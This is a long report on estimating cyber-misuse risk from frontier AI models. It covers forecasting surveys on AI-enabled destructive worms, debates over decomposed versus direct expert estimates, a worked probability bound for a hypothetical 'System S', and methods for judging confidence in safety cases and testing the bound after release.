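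Participants compared two situations. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers to write "elite exploits" when working alone and full time for three months. These exploits spread without any action by the victim, run the attacker's code with at least administrator privileges, and work against software on more than 10 million systems. The default version of this second situation also assumes that the models have no safeguards and that anyone can download them.

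The risk model has three parts for each class of attacker. Capability is the probability that the attackers in a class could build a worm that destroys or encrypts data. Willingness is the probability that at least one of them would release such a worm within a year if able to. Multiplying the two gives the class's chance of attacking, p, and the chance of at least one attack from the five classes is

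> P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected damage from the first major worm. The model covers only the first worm because that worm could change what follows, by prompting better security or inspiring imitators. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures themselves, and used a range of $1 billion to $150 billion with the survey answers.

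The table gives the median estimates from the second wave, before any further AI progress. It groups attackers by the highest OC level at which they can operate.

| Highest level | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters | Able to write the exploit: authors | Able: experts | Able: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OC2 | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
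| OC3 | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| OC4 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| OC5 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Halstead and Righetti's own estimates show how an analyst can reason from very little data. They put the number of hobbyist hackers at about a million. Individuals released four to nine destructively motivated worms between 1998 and 2005, so it is almost certain that at least one hobbyist would do so again if able. For the most capable states, NotPetya is the only case in 26 years, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year. They also multiply a 0.4% to 4% annual chance of war between such states by a 20% to 50% chance that one of them would then use a worm, which gives 0.1% to 2% a year. For criminal groups, they reason mainly from incentives. The gang behind the 2008 Conficker worm never used it for a major attack because it had spread so far that they feared arrest.

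Differences over willingness have a large effect on the result. A rough calculation from the medians, including separate estimates for the rest of the work of building a worm, gives a baseline annual chance of attack of 4% using the paper's own estimates, 38% using the experts' and 26% using the superforecasters'. Most of the gap between the paper's figure and the experts' comes from the willingness of the most capable states, since both sets of estimates treat it as nearly certain that these states have the ability. The experts' 35% estimate for that willingness is based on only four people's answers. Individual answers about willingness ranged from near zero to more than 60% for every class of actor.

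In the first wave, participants had also estimated the overall risk directly, without going through the model.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| Same chance if AI gives hackers elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
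| Same damage if AI gives hackers elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The experts estimate that the chance of a $10 billion worm rises by a factor of 3.5, and the superforecasters estimate a factor of 3. The risk model leads to a similar conclusion about size, since elite exploits add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

A system that gave hackers this ability without safeguards would raise the chance of a $10 billion worm by about 10 percentage points on the superforecasters' figures and about 29 on the experts', both far above a 1% bound. Safeguards like those assumed for S, which leave 20% of the extra incidents, would cut the lower figure to about 2 points, which is still above the bound.

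### Why some answers are hard to believe

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausibly high. Large worms have done about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. Smaller worms could add to that, but because worms spread exponentially, the largest should account for most of the total.

The form of the question may explain part of the excess. Participants gave probabilities for ranges of total damage, and the organisers calculated an average that participants could then adjust. The median superforecaster put a 0.1% chance on damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That probability alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the yearly average, and few people can tell whether they believe 0.1% or 0.01%. A question about the chance of exceeding a threshold is less sensitive to this problem, which is another reason to state the bound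 for S as an exceedance probability.

The survey also left out much of the procedure described above. Participants never discussed their answers. Halstead and Righetti withheld their own estimates to avoid influencing participants, but now think it would have been better to share those estimates and the reasoning behind them. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Nobody can score the conditional forecasts unless the condition comes true.

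### Release policies and dates that now look late

The survey also compared three ways of releasing a model that meets the condition:

1. The developer publishes the weights, and the model refuses nothing.
2. The developer keeps the weights, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits, and defends it against jailbreaks.
3. The public gets the protected model for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers use an unrestricted version. The developer then publishes the weights.

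The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the second and third policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release, but estimates of the reduction varied widely. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers, and many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights and sell exploits as a service. Several doubted that four months would be long enough to find and patch the important flaws, and some thought the eventual open release would undo most of the benefit.

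How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast they can use it. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of popular software install a patch within two weeks to three months. Replacing old software with new software that developers have already checked with AI would take longer, perhaps 6 to 12 months. They therefore expect the risk to rise soon after a capable model appears, but are unsure about the longer term.

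Respondents expected AI to take years to meet the condition. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives median dates of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, while their detailed results give 2032 and 2030. All four dates now look too late. According to Anthropic, in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos did so 181 times with the same flaws. None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed had every feature of an elite exploit, and expert teams with large computing budgets had produced them. Halstead and Righetti still could not rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet the condition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

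### Total risk or one step at a time

SaferAI asks experts about individual steps of an attack and uses their answers to calculate the total damage. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has argued in a public exchange with its team that experts would probably give better answers if they were shown everything known about the new model and then asked directly how much damage it will cause in a year.

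Roger objects to letting a fixed model's arithmetic produce the answer, mainly because the model can leave out considerations large enough to change that answer completely. Profitable attacks may draw in many more criminals, defenders may adapt, perhaps with the help of the same AI, and a government may intervene. An expert can take all of this into account when estimating the total, but not when estimating a single step. Roger supports using models and narrow estimates to inform the expert's overall judgement, and he wants experts to explain their reasoning so that others can check it.

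He also thinks the step-by-step approach can hide disagreement. Suppose ten experts agree on the estimate for every step but would give very different overall estimates. They must disagree about how the steps combine, or about something the model omits. If the organisers multiply the agreed estimates, they replace that disagreement with their own model, and the range they publish will be too narrow.

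SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier. It cites older research in which breaking up a question improved estimates, but acknowledges that those findings may not carry over to cyberattacks. In its experience, experts interpret even narrow questions differently. Asked about total risk, one might imagine a wave of petty fraud and another a single attack on a power grid, and nobody would notice that they were answering different questions. If the scenario is fixed first, any remaining disagreement is about the numbers. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to protect first.

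SaferAI says the biggest weakness of its models is probably that they are static and so don't capture adaptation. The team could link the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the result worse. SaferAI doubts that experts account for these effects any better in their heads. It also says it doesn't know whether the accuracy gained by asking narrow questions remains once the answers are combined.

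Halstead and Righetti used both approaches and got different results. Asked directly, their participants put the baseline chance of a $10 billion worm at about 12% and 5%. The rough calculation from the separate medians gave 38% and 26%, but those figures cover any major worm, including those that cost only $1 billion. If half of those worms reached $10 billion, the calculation would give 19% and 13%, still well above the direct answers. The direct answers are closer to the historical rate of one $10 billion worm since 2009, but a single event is weak evidence. The two sets of answers also came from different waves, and the first wave had twice as many experts.

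To settle the dispute, researchers would need questions whose answers will become known. They could randomly assign similar experts to two groups, give both the same evidence about a new AI model, and ask about outcomes over a year, such as the number of ransomware victims or of insured losses above $10 million. One group would estimate each total directly, and the other would estimate the steps. The researchers should score both the best guesses and how often the truth falls inside the stated ranges. The study should cover many outcomes, including some where attackers or defenders changed their behaviour sharply, because Roger expects the step-by-step approach to fail in those cases. It couldn't test forecasts of billion-dollar incidents, which are too rare. SaferAI would like to use both methods, with the direct estimates correcting the detailed models, but says it has lacked the time and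 money.

Until someone runs such a comparison, a developer should ask experts for both step-by-step and direct estimates, and explain any large gap between them. If the experts' estimates for the steps in S imply a 2% chance of a billion-dollar incident, but the same experts say 6% when asked directly, they are probably considering something the risk model omits.

### Forecasts for the whole world

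Larger panels have estimated the chance of major harm from AI in general. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, researchers asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. The experts and superforecasters estimated that, if such an event occurs, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031 and an even chance it will happen by 2035. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 15% to 18% by 2031, or about 3% a year.

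Another panel was far more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, a category that includes cyber offence.

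The Delphi study's probability that one category causes a catastrophe in five years is therefore higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's probability that AI as a whole causes a much smaller event. The clause about intangible harm may explain some of the difference. The 18 estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. If the risks were independent, the estimates would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but experts who rate risks one at a time may not notice the combined probability their answers imply.

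Neither panel's forecast bounds the probability of serious cyber harm from misuse of S. The Forecasting Research Institute's question covers every AI system, and respondents expected such events to come as often from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as from cyberattacks. They also mentioned military systems and transport accidents. An event could qualify with 50 deaths and little financial damage, and it could be AI-driven even if S made no difference.

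Dividing the forecast among systems doesn't solve this. Suppose that half of the 3% a year came from cyber misuse costing over $100 billion, and that S were one of ten equally dangerous systems. Its share would be 0.15% a year, below 1%. But the damage threshold for S is $1 billion, and with a tail index of 1, there are 100 times as many incidents above $1 billion as above $100 billion. The annual chance of at least one such incident from misuse of S would then be about 14%. All the steps after the 3% are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on them.

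The same panel made other forecasts that may be more useful to someone assessing S because anyone can check them. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. Like other cybercrime totals, these figures provide little information about billion-dollar incidents. But once the FBI publishes its figure for 2026, organisers can see which forecasters came close and weight their answers about S accordingly.

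## Turning estimates into an upper bound

Multiplying the five invented inputs for System S gives the expected number of incidents that would count against the claim:

> 200 groups × 5 attempts × 1% added chance of success × 20% left by safeguards × 1% above $1 billion = 0.02 incidents a year

If these incidents arrive independently, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − exp(−0.02), or just under 2%. This exceeds the claimed limit of 1%, so the claim fails on the central values, even before accounting for uncertainty.

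### From five ranges to one

The figure of 0.02 is correct if all five inputs are averages, as the example has assumed so far. But experts often give a median, the value they think is as likely to be too low as too high. When the range extends further above the median than below it, the median is lower than the average, so multiplying the medians understates the risk.

To see by how much, we can treat the same five numbers as medians and give each a 90% range, from the median divided by 3.16 (the square root of ten) to the median multiplied by 3.16. The range for the number of groups is then about 63 to 632, and the range for the share of incidents remaining after safeguards is about 6% to 63%. For the added chance of success, the new median and range replace the earlier middle value of 0.6 percentage points and the wider range around it.

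We also assume that each input follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. An input is then as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. This simplification puts the share left by safeguards above 100% in about one draw in a hundred, which is impossible, but the error hardly affects the result.

Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms. If the inputs are independent, the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so five equal ranges combine into one that is √5, or about 2.24, times as wide on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 3.16 either way for each input becomes a factor of 3.16^2.24, or about 13, either way for the product. The expected number of incidents then has a 90% range of 0.0015 to 0.26, and the chance of at least one incident ranges from 0.15% to 23%, with the median still at 2%.

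The average is higher than the median because the largest values lie much further from the median than the smallest ones do. For a lognormal quantity, the average is the median times exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here s is 1.57, which gives a factor of 3.4 and an expected 0.068 incidents a year. The average probability of at least one incident is about 5.5%, a little below 6.8%, because S would cause several incidents in the worst cases and the claim is only about whether at least one occurs.

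If the five numbers were instead averages with equally wide ranges, the average probability would be about 1.8%. An analyst who doesn't ask the experts which kind of number they gave could be wrong by a factor of three.

To bring the average probability down from 5.5% to 1%, the central rate would have to fall by a factor of between six and seven, from 0.02 to about 0.003. If safeguards alone produced this reduction, they would have to cut the share of extra incidents that still occur from 20% to 3%. To be 95% sure that the probability is no more than 1%, the developer would need a central rate about 26 times lower than 0.02, and safeguards alone would have to cut that share to less than 1%.

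### Inputs that are wrong together

Independent errors partly cancel, since one input may be too high while another is too low. But some errors would shift several inputs in the same direction. If S is more capable than it appeared in tests, more groups will want to use it, each attempt will be more likely to succeed, and attackers may take on larger targets. The table shows how the example changes as the correlation between the logarithms of the inputs rises.

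| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the rate, as a multiple of its median | 13 | 86 | 316 |
| Median probability | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Average probability | 5.5% | 13% | 18% |
| 95th percentile of the probability | 23% | 82% | 99.8% |

With full correlation, all five inputs reach the top of their ranges at once, and 3.16 to the fifth power is about 316. The median is the same in all three cases, so a developer who published only a central estimate would hide the effect of correlation.

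The last column is hard to believe as a forecast. Its 95th percentile is more than six extra billion-dollar incidents a year from a single AI system, while worms have caused about two in the 16 years since 2009. An analyst who gets such a result should conclude that the ranges are too wide or the correlation is too strong, and look for evidence to narrow the ranges. Errors in some inputs also tend to offset each other. Crime records give better evidence of the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate than of either one alone, so an analyst who has overestimated the attempts has probably underestimated the success rate.

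Few experts could say whether a correlation should be 0.3 or 0.6, so it is easier to model the common cause, which is S's true capability. Each run of a simulation can first draw a value for that capability, then draw the number of groups, the number of attempts and the chance of success from ranges that depend on it. Reviewers can argue about those ranges much more productively than about a correlation coefficient.

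### One averaged probability or a limit with a confidence level

A developer could compare either the average of 5.5% or the 95th percentile of 23% with the 1% in the claim. The average combines uncertainty about the inputs and the chance of an incident into a single degree of belief, so someone who accepted all the ranges would treat 5.5% as the fair basis for a bet. The percentile keeps the two separate, as in "we are 95% confident that the chance is at most 23%".

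A probability attached to another probability can be confusing. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose past predictions of sunshine were right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster, and it would still make sense if the forecast were itself a probability.

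A limit with 95% confidence sounds stricter than an average, but this depends on what happens in the other 5% of cases. If S met a 1% limit with 95% confidence under the lognormal ranges, its average probability would be only about a quarter of a percent. In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright work out the worst case for someone who says only that they have a doubt of x that the probability is below y. All the belief below the limit might sit exactly at y, and all the rest at certain failure. The overall probability can then be as high as

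> x + y − xy

If a developer is 95% confident that the chance of a billion-dollar incident is below 1%, the overall chance could still be as high as 5.95% (5% + 95% × 1%). To guarantee an overall chance below 1% from such a statement alone, the developer would need to be, for example, 99.5% confident that the chance is below 0.5%.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 12 experts judged how often a safety system would fail when needed. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90% confident that the system would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their beliefs implied a failure probability of 1 in 100. Safety assessors often deal with this by claiming less reliability than the evidence suggests. For example, they might treat a system that probably fails once in 10,000 demands as one that fails once in 1,000.

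Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, tested whether that habit is sound. On prior belief alone, an expert would have to be 99.91% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. An expert who is 99% confident that it fails less than once in 2,000 demands can at first claim only about 1 in 95, but after 50 demands without a failure the figure improves to about 1 in 1,750. Nobody can collect such evidence for S before release, because each demand is a whole year of public use.

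For S, the developer should compare the average with 1%, because the claim expresses a degree of belief about a single year. The developer should also publish the 95th percentile, since two systems with the same average can differ greatly in how much better evidence might change the estimate.

### Finding the input that matters most

Doubling any of the five inputs doubles the expected number of incidents, so the input with the widest range contributes most to the uncertainty. An analyst can check this by moving each input to the ends of its range while holding the others at their central values. In the example, setting one input to its high end raises the chance from 2% to about 6%, and setting one to its low end lowers it to about 0.6%.

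The second result shows that a developer could make S appear to meet the 1% claim by choosing a favourable value for just one input, even within its stated range. Reviewers should therefore look most closely at inputs whose ranges the developer chose without much evidence.

When all five ranges are equally wide, learning one input exactly lowers the 95th percentile of the rate only from 13 times its median to 10 times. In practice, the share of incidents above $1 billion probably deserves a wider range than the others. If it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, it would contribute as much to the variance of the total as the other four inputs combined, and the 95th percentile would rise to 26 times the median. Research on the largest losses would then tell the developer more about the risk than another round of tests on S, but it wouldn't reduce the risk, whereas better safeguards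 would.

### Adding what the scenarios leave out

For a real system, the analyst would also have to correct for missing scenarios, and the result depends on the method used. If the included scenarios cover three-quarters of the risk, dividing 0.02 by 0.75 gives about 0.027 incidents a year. Adding a fixed allowance of 0.002 instead gives 0.022.

The two methods give different results when the developer improves the safeguards. If the estimated probability for the listed scenarios fell tenfold to 0.002, dividing by the coverage would give 0.0027, while adding a fixed allowance would give 0.004. Dividing by the coverage assumes that safeguards work equally well against attacks nobody listed, while a fixed allowance assumes they don't help against those attacks at all. The allowance is safer for an upper bound, but the developer can't get the bound below it without new evidence.

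Monitoring for new kinds of attack would provide some of that evidence. But Barrett and colleagues point out that if a reviewer doubts the monitoring will catch a novel attack in time, the developer has to assess the risk that it won't, which means estimating the damage from an attack that nobody can yet describe. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit the damage whatever the attack turns out to be.

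### Doubt about the argument itself

Every probability so far assumes that the risk model is basically right. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show why this matters most when the answer is very small. An analysis gives the probability of a disaster if its argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

> P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

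Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer of S improves its safeguards until the estimated chance of a billion-dollar incident is 0.1%. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument for this estimate is unsound, in which case the risk would be 10%. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. About five-sixths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound, so further work on the safeguards would do little to lower the total unless it also gave the reviewer more reason to trust the argument.

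The claim still holds at 0.6%, but only narrowly. A 10% chance that the argument is unsound would account for the full 1% by itself. Applying the same 5% doubt to the present estimate for S would raise it only from 5.5% to 5.7%. An argument for a low risk therefore has to be much more reliable than an argument for a high one.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. A calculation mistake led to the loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. For S, the equivalent would be multiplying medians as if they were averages. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers, who understood the physics, left an important reaction out of their model. Leaving attacks on shared suppliers out of the model for S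 would be a similar mistake. Lord Kelvin relied on an incomplete theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. A comparable error for S might be to assume that large cyber losses follow a power law when AI has changed how they arise.

The chance of such mistakes is not tiny. Ord and colleagues consider an error rate of one in a thousand reasonable for a simple calculation. At that rate, a risk model with 50 such calculations would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one slip, though many slips would be harmless. Ord and colleagues also cite a study which estimated, after adjusting for uneven scrutiny between journals, that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers deserve retraction. Papers can be wrong without deserving retraction, so serious errors are probably more common than that.

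One of their examples is a safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. An analysis behind the report put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, over a million times the estimated risk. The report did contain a mistake. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. Two other researchers noticed this only after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but the case shows that expert reviewers can miss a basic error.

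Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument is more reason to raise a near-zero estimate than to lower it, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but much higher. They admit that the most difficult part of the formula is choosing a value for the risk if the argument is unsound. In the example, changing that value from 10% to 2% would lower the total from 0.6% to about 0.2%. A developer can at least publish the value it used and the reason for it.

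### Independent reviewers and second arguments

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose a separate team, using another method, also finds a 0.1% risk for the improved version of S. If each argument has an independent 5% chance of being unsound, both are unsound only 0.25% of the time. If the risk is still 10% when both are unsound, the total risk falls from 0.6% to about 0.12%.

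The teams' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. The teams may use the same loss records, consult the same experts or share a belief about how attackers behave. If the second argument is unsound half the time when the first one is, the total is about 0.35%, so adding the second argument removes less than half of the risk. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem in software. Engineers sometimes have different teams write several versions of a program, hoping that the versions will fail on different inputs. Experiments found much less benefit than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. The share of incidents above $1 billion is likely to be similarly hard for every team assessing S to estimate.

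A reviewer who sees the developer's answer first may also stop checking the reasoning once it seems acceptable. It would be better for one team to build its own estimate from the raw evidence before seeing the developer's. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of separate replication. They also recommend having a red team try to demonstrate a risk while a blue team tries to assess it objectively. The two teams then criticise each other's work in several rounds.

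Barrett and colleagues want challengers from inside the company, followed by outsiders whose explicit aim is to find flaws. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. Reviewers of S should also be able to publish their own estimate, since an approval or refusal alone would not show how far it differed from the company's.

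### How much confidence a safety case can carry

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up. Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability argument of Goemans and colleagues. The method, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, examines an argument's logic, its probability, the objections to it and the risks that remain. The reviewer checks the logic before assigning any probabilities, because a precise probability is meaningless if the argument is invalid.

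Barrett and colleagues expanded a small part of the case, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the system goes offline within one more. Each has evidence and a supporting assumption, for instance that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembles a real emergency. A final assumption is that the steps follow each other without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave these seven elements illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%.

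If the seven elements are independent, multiplying their confidence levels gives 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method subtracts the total doubt from 100%, which gives a lower limit on confidence however the doubts are related. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the lower limit is zero. For 95% confidence in the claim under either method, each element would need about 99.3%. The full case has many more elements, and Barrett and colleagues think such high confidence would be very hard to achieve in any claim about future events.

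These methods can also penalise careful work, because splitting a vague assumption into three explicit ones adds two more places for doubt, even if it makes the argument clearer. Bloomfield and Rushby let the analyst adjust for this by hand, but that requires another subjective judgement. They recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument rather than as a reliable measure of confidence in it.

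Used that way, the numbers can help decide which doubts to investigate first. In the seven-day example, removing a doubt about detection raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing one about the shutdown raises it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by adding this gain to the chance that the doubt is correct, then dividing by the effort needed to investigate it. Multiplying the gain by the chance, instead of adding them, would prevent a likely doubt with little effect on confidence from outranking an unlikely one with a large effect.

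Barrett and colleagues also suggest gaining confidence by claiming less. A developer who cannot defend the claim that "the system poses no cyber risk" may still be able to defend the claim that the chance of harm above a stated size is at most a stated percentage. The claim about S takes this form. The risk estimate then becomes part of the argument, and reviewers can ask how confident they are in the estimate instead of whether the risk is exactly zero.

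### What a clean record can prove

Experience might seem the best answer to doubts about a model. Littlewood and Strigini showed how slowly it builds confidence that failures are rare. Suppose a program has run for a time t without failing, and the tester had no earlier opinion about its failure rate. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for a further time u without failing is

> t / (t + u)

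A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only even odds of running for another thousand without failing. To get even odds for the next billion hours, a tester would need to have watched the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The 1% bound for S is far less demanding than that, but S can't run for thousands of years in a laboratory. By the same formula, a 99% chance of an incident-free year would require 99 incident-free years. The earlier figure of 300 years is higher because it was for a confidence limit, with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 1%, while the 99-year figure is for a probability averaged over possible rates.

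A developer could point to its record with other systems instead. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten releases without a disaster would give 11/12, or about 92%. Even that figure is generous, because it treats the new system as similar to the old ones.

Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically. Strong conclusions require strong prior reasons, such as evidence that a system can't fail at all, which can support a much stronger claim than evidence that it fails rarely. Bishop and colleagues show that even a modest belief that a system can't fail grows as failure-free tests accumulate. The inability argument claims that failure is impossible in this sense. Without it, the developer of a highly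 capable model has to defend a small but non-zero probability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, and always applies to a claim together with the confidence in it. They disagree with people who have cited the 1993 paper as if it set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, they note, but other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results can be trusted. Such doubts would be much greater for a simulation of a year of criminals' behavior.

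### The dispute over false precision

Some safety engineers think nobody should attempt calculations like the one for S. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues they respect who see the demand for probabilities as "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about measuring confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. Several doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

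The example gives them some support. Its 90% range runs from 0.15% to 23% even with independent inputs, and all the ranges are invented. A press release that reported "a 2.0% risk" would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Very small numbers are the most misleading. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in the underlying physics must be far greater.

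Murray and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that analysts can make overall claims with high confidence, despite the problems with safety cases, by giving each input a range and simulating the results. But a simulation only carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. It can support a confident claim only if the resulting range is well below the limit, which is not the case for S.

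The calculation is still worth doing because the decision can't wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on before they warned against the launch. When doing nothing is also a choice, a decision-maker has to work with rough and contested probabilities.

Numbers also make it possible to show that a prediction was wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If losses then stay flat, its makers have to explain the failure, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase risk could fit almost any outcome. Littlewood and Strigini add that critics who prefer better engineering practices to numbers still have to say which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities.

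False precision is therefore a good objection to quoting 2% alone, but not to the calculation behind it. The range for S is wide, but it still supports a definite decision because the central estimate, the average and the 95th percentile all exceed 1%. The calculation also shows that the safeguards would have to be six to seven times as effective to change this decision, and that a favourable value for a single input could bring the estimate below 1% without reducing the actual risk. The objection would be much stronger if a better-protected version gave an average of 0.9%. An error in any one input could then reverse the decision, so a regulator would have good reason to demand a margin.

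No developer appears to have published a bound of this kind for cyber misuse. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents discussed earlier give no probability limit. Barrett and colleagues wrote a claim in the same form as the one for S, but left the damage, the deaths and the percentage as the placeholders X, Y and Z.

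## Testing the bound after release

System S will probably get through its first year without a billion-dollar incident whether the 1% claim is right or wrong. A year without one is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%. A reviewer who initially thought the two risks equally plausible would be 52% confident in the lower one after such a year. Reaching odds of ten to one would take 25 such years, which is longer than S will be in use.

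A billion-dollar incident would be much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as likely if the higher risk is the true one. But the developer needs a way to find an error in the bound before such an incident happens.

### Counting smaller incidents

The invented inputs for S imply an average of 2 extra incidents a year that each do more than $10 million of damage. If these incidents arrive independently, a reviewer can calculate how likely any given count is. The table compares the predicted rate with one three times as high.

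| Incidents in the year | Chance if the true rate is 2 | Chance if the true rate is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 or 2 | 54.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 to 5 | 30.7% | 38.4% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 55.4% |

Six or more incidents would therefore be strong evidence against the model. Fewer than six would not show that the model is right, because even if the true rate were three times the predicted rate, there would be a 45% chance of seeing fewer than six. Incidents may also cluster, for instance when several gangs use the same jailbreak, which would make high counts more likely than the table shows.

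The 1.7% also assumes that the rate is exactly 2, but no developer could know the rate exactly. Suppose instead that 2 is an average, and that the four inputs behind it are independent and each span a factor of ten, as they did earlier. The chance of six or more incidents is then about 9%. Seeing six would raise the estimated rate to about 5 a year, and the expected number of billion-dollar incidents from 0.02 to 0.05. Seeing none would lower the rate to about 0.5 and the expected number of billion-dollar incidents to 0.005, which would satisfy the 1% limit. A year without $10 million incidents is much more informative than a year without billion-dollar incidents, provided that investigators would have noticed the incidents.

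Lowering the cut-off further makes the test more sensitive. If a tail index of 1 also held for smaller losses, S would cause 20 incidents a year above $1 million, and the probability of counting 30 or more would be about 2%. A count 50% above the expected number would then be about as surprising as a count three times the expected number at $10 million. However, a count of small frauds is weak evidence of whether someone will break into a supplier that thousands of companies use.

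None of these counts tests the last input, the 1% share of incidents that pass $1 billion. Attacks on shared software and suppliers provide the best early evidence about that share. In the earlier invented split, S causes only 0.1 such attacks above $10 million a year. Two in one year would therefore have a probability of about 0.5%, and would be a reason to revise the estimate even if the total count looked normal.

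### Connecting a loss to one AI system

To count an incident, investigators have to connect a victim's loss to someone's use of S. The victim must report the attack and what it cost. Forensic specialists must identify the attacker, or at least the servers and code involved, and the developer must find matching activity in its logs. The panel must then judge what the attacker would have done without S. If any of this evidence is missing, the panel should estimate the probability that the incident qualifies, and reviewers should add that fraction to the count. Ten unresolved cases at 20% each would add two incidents.

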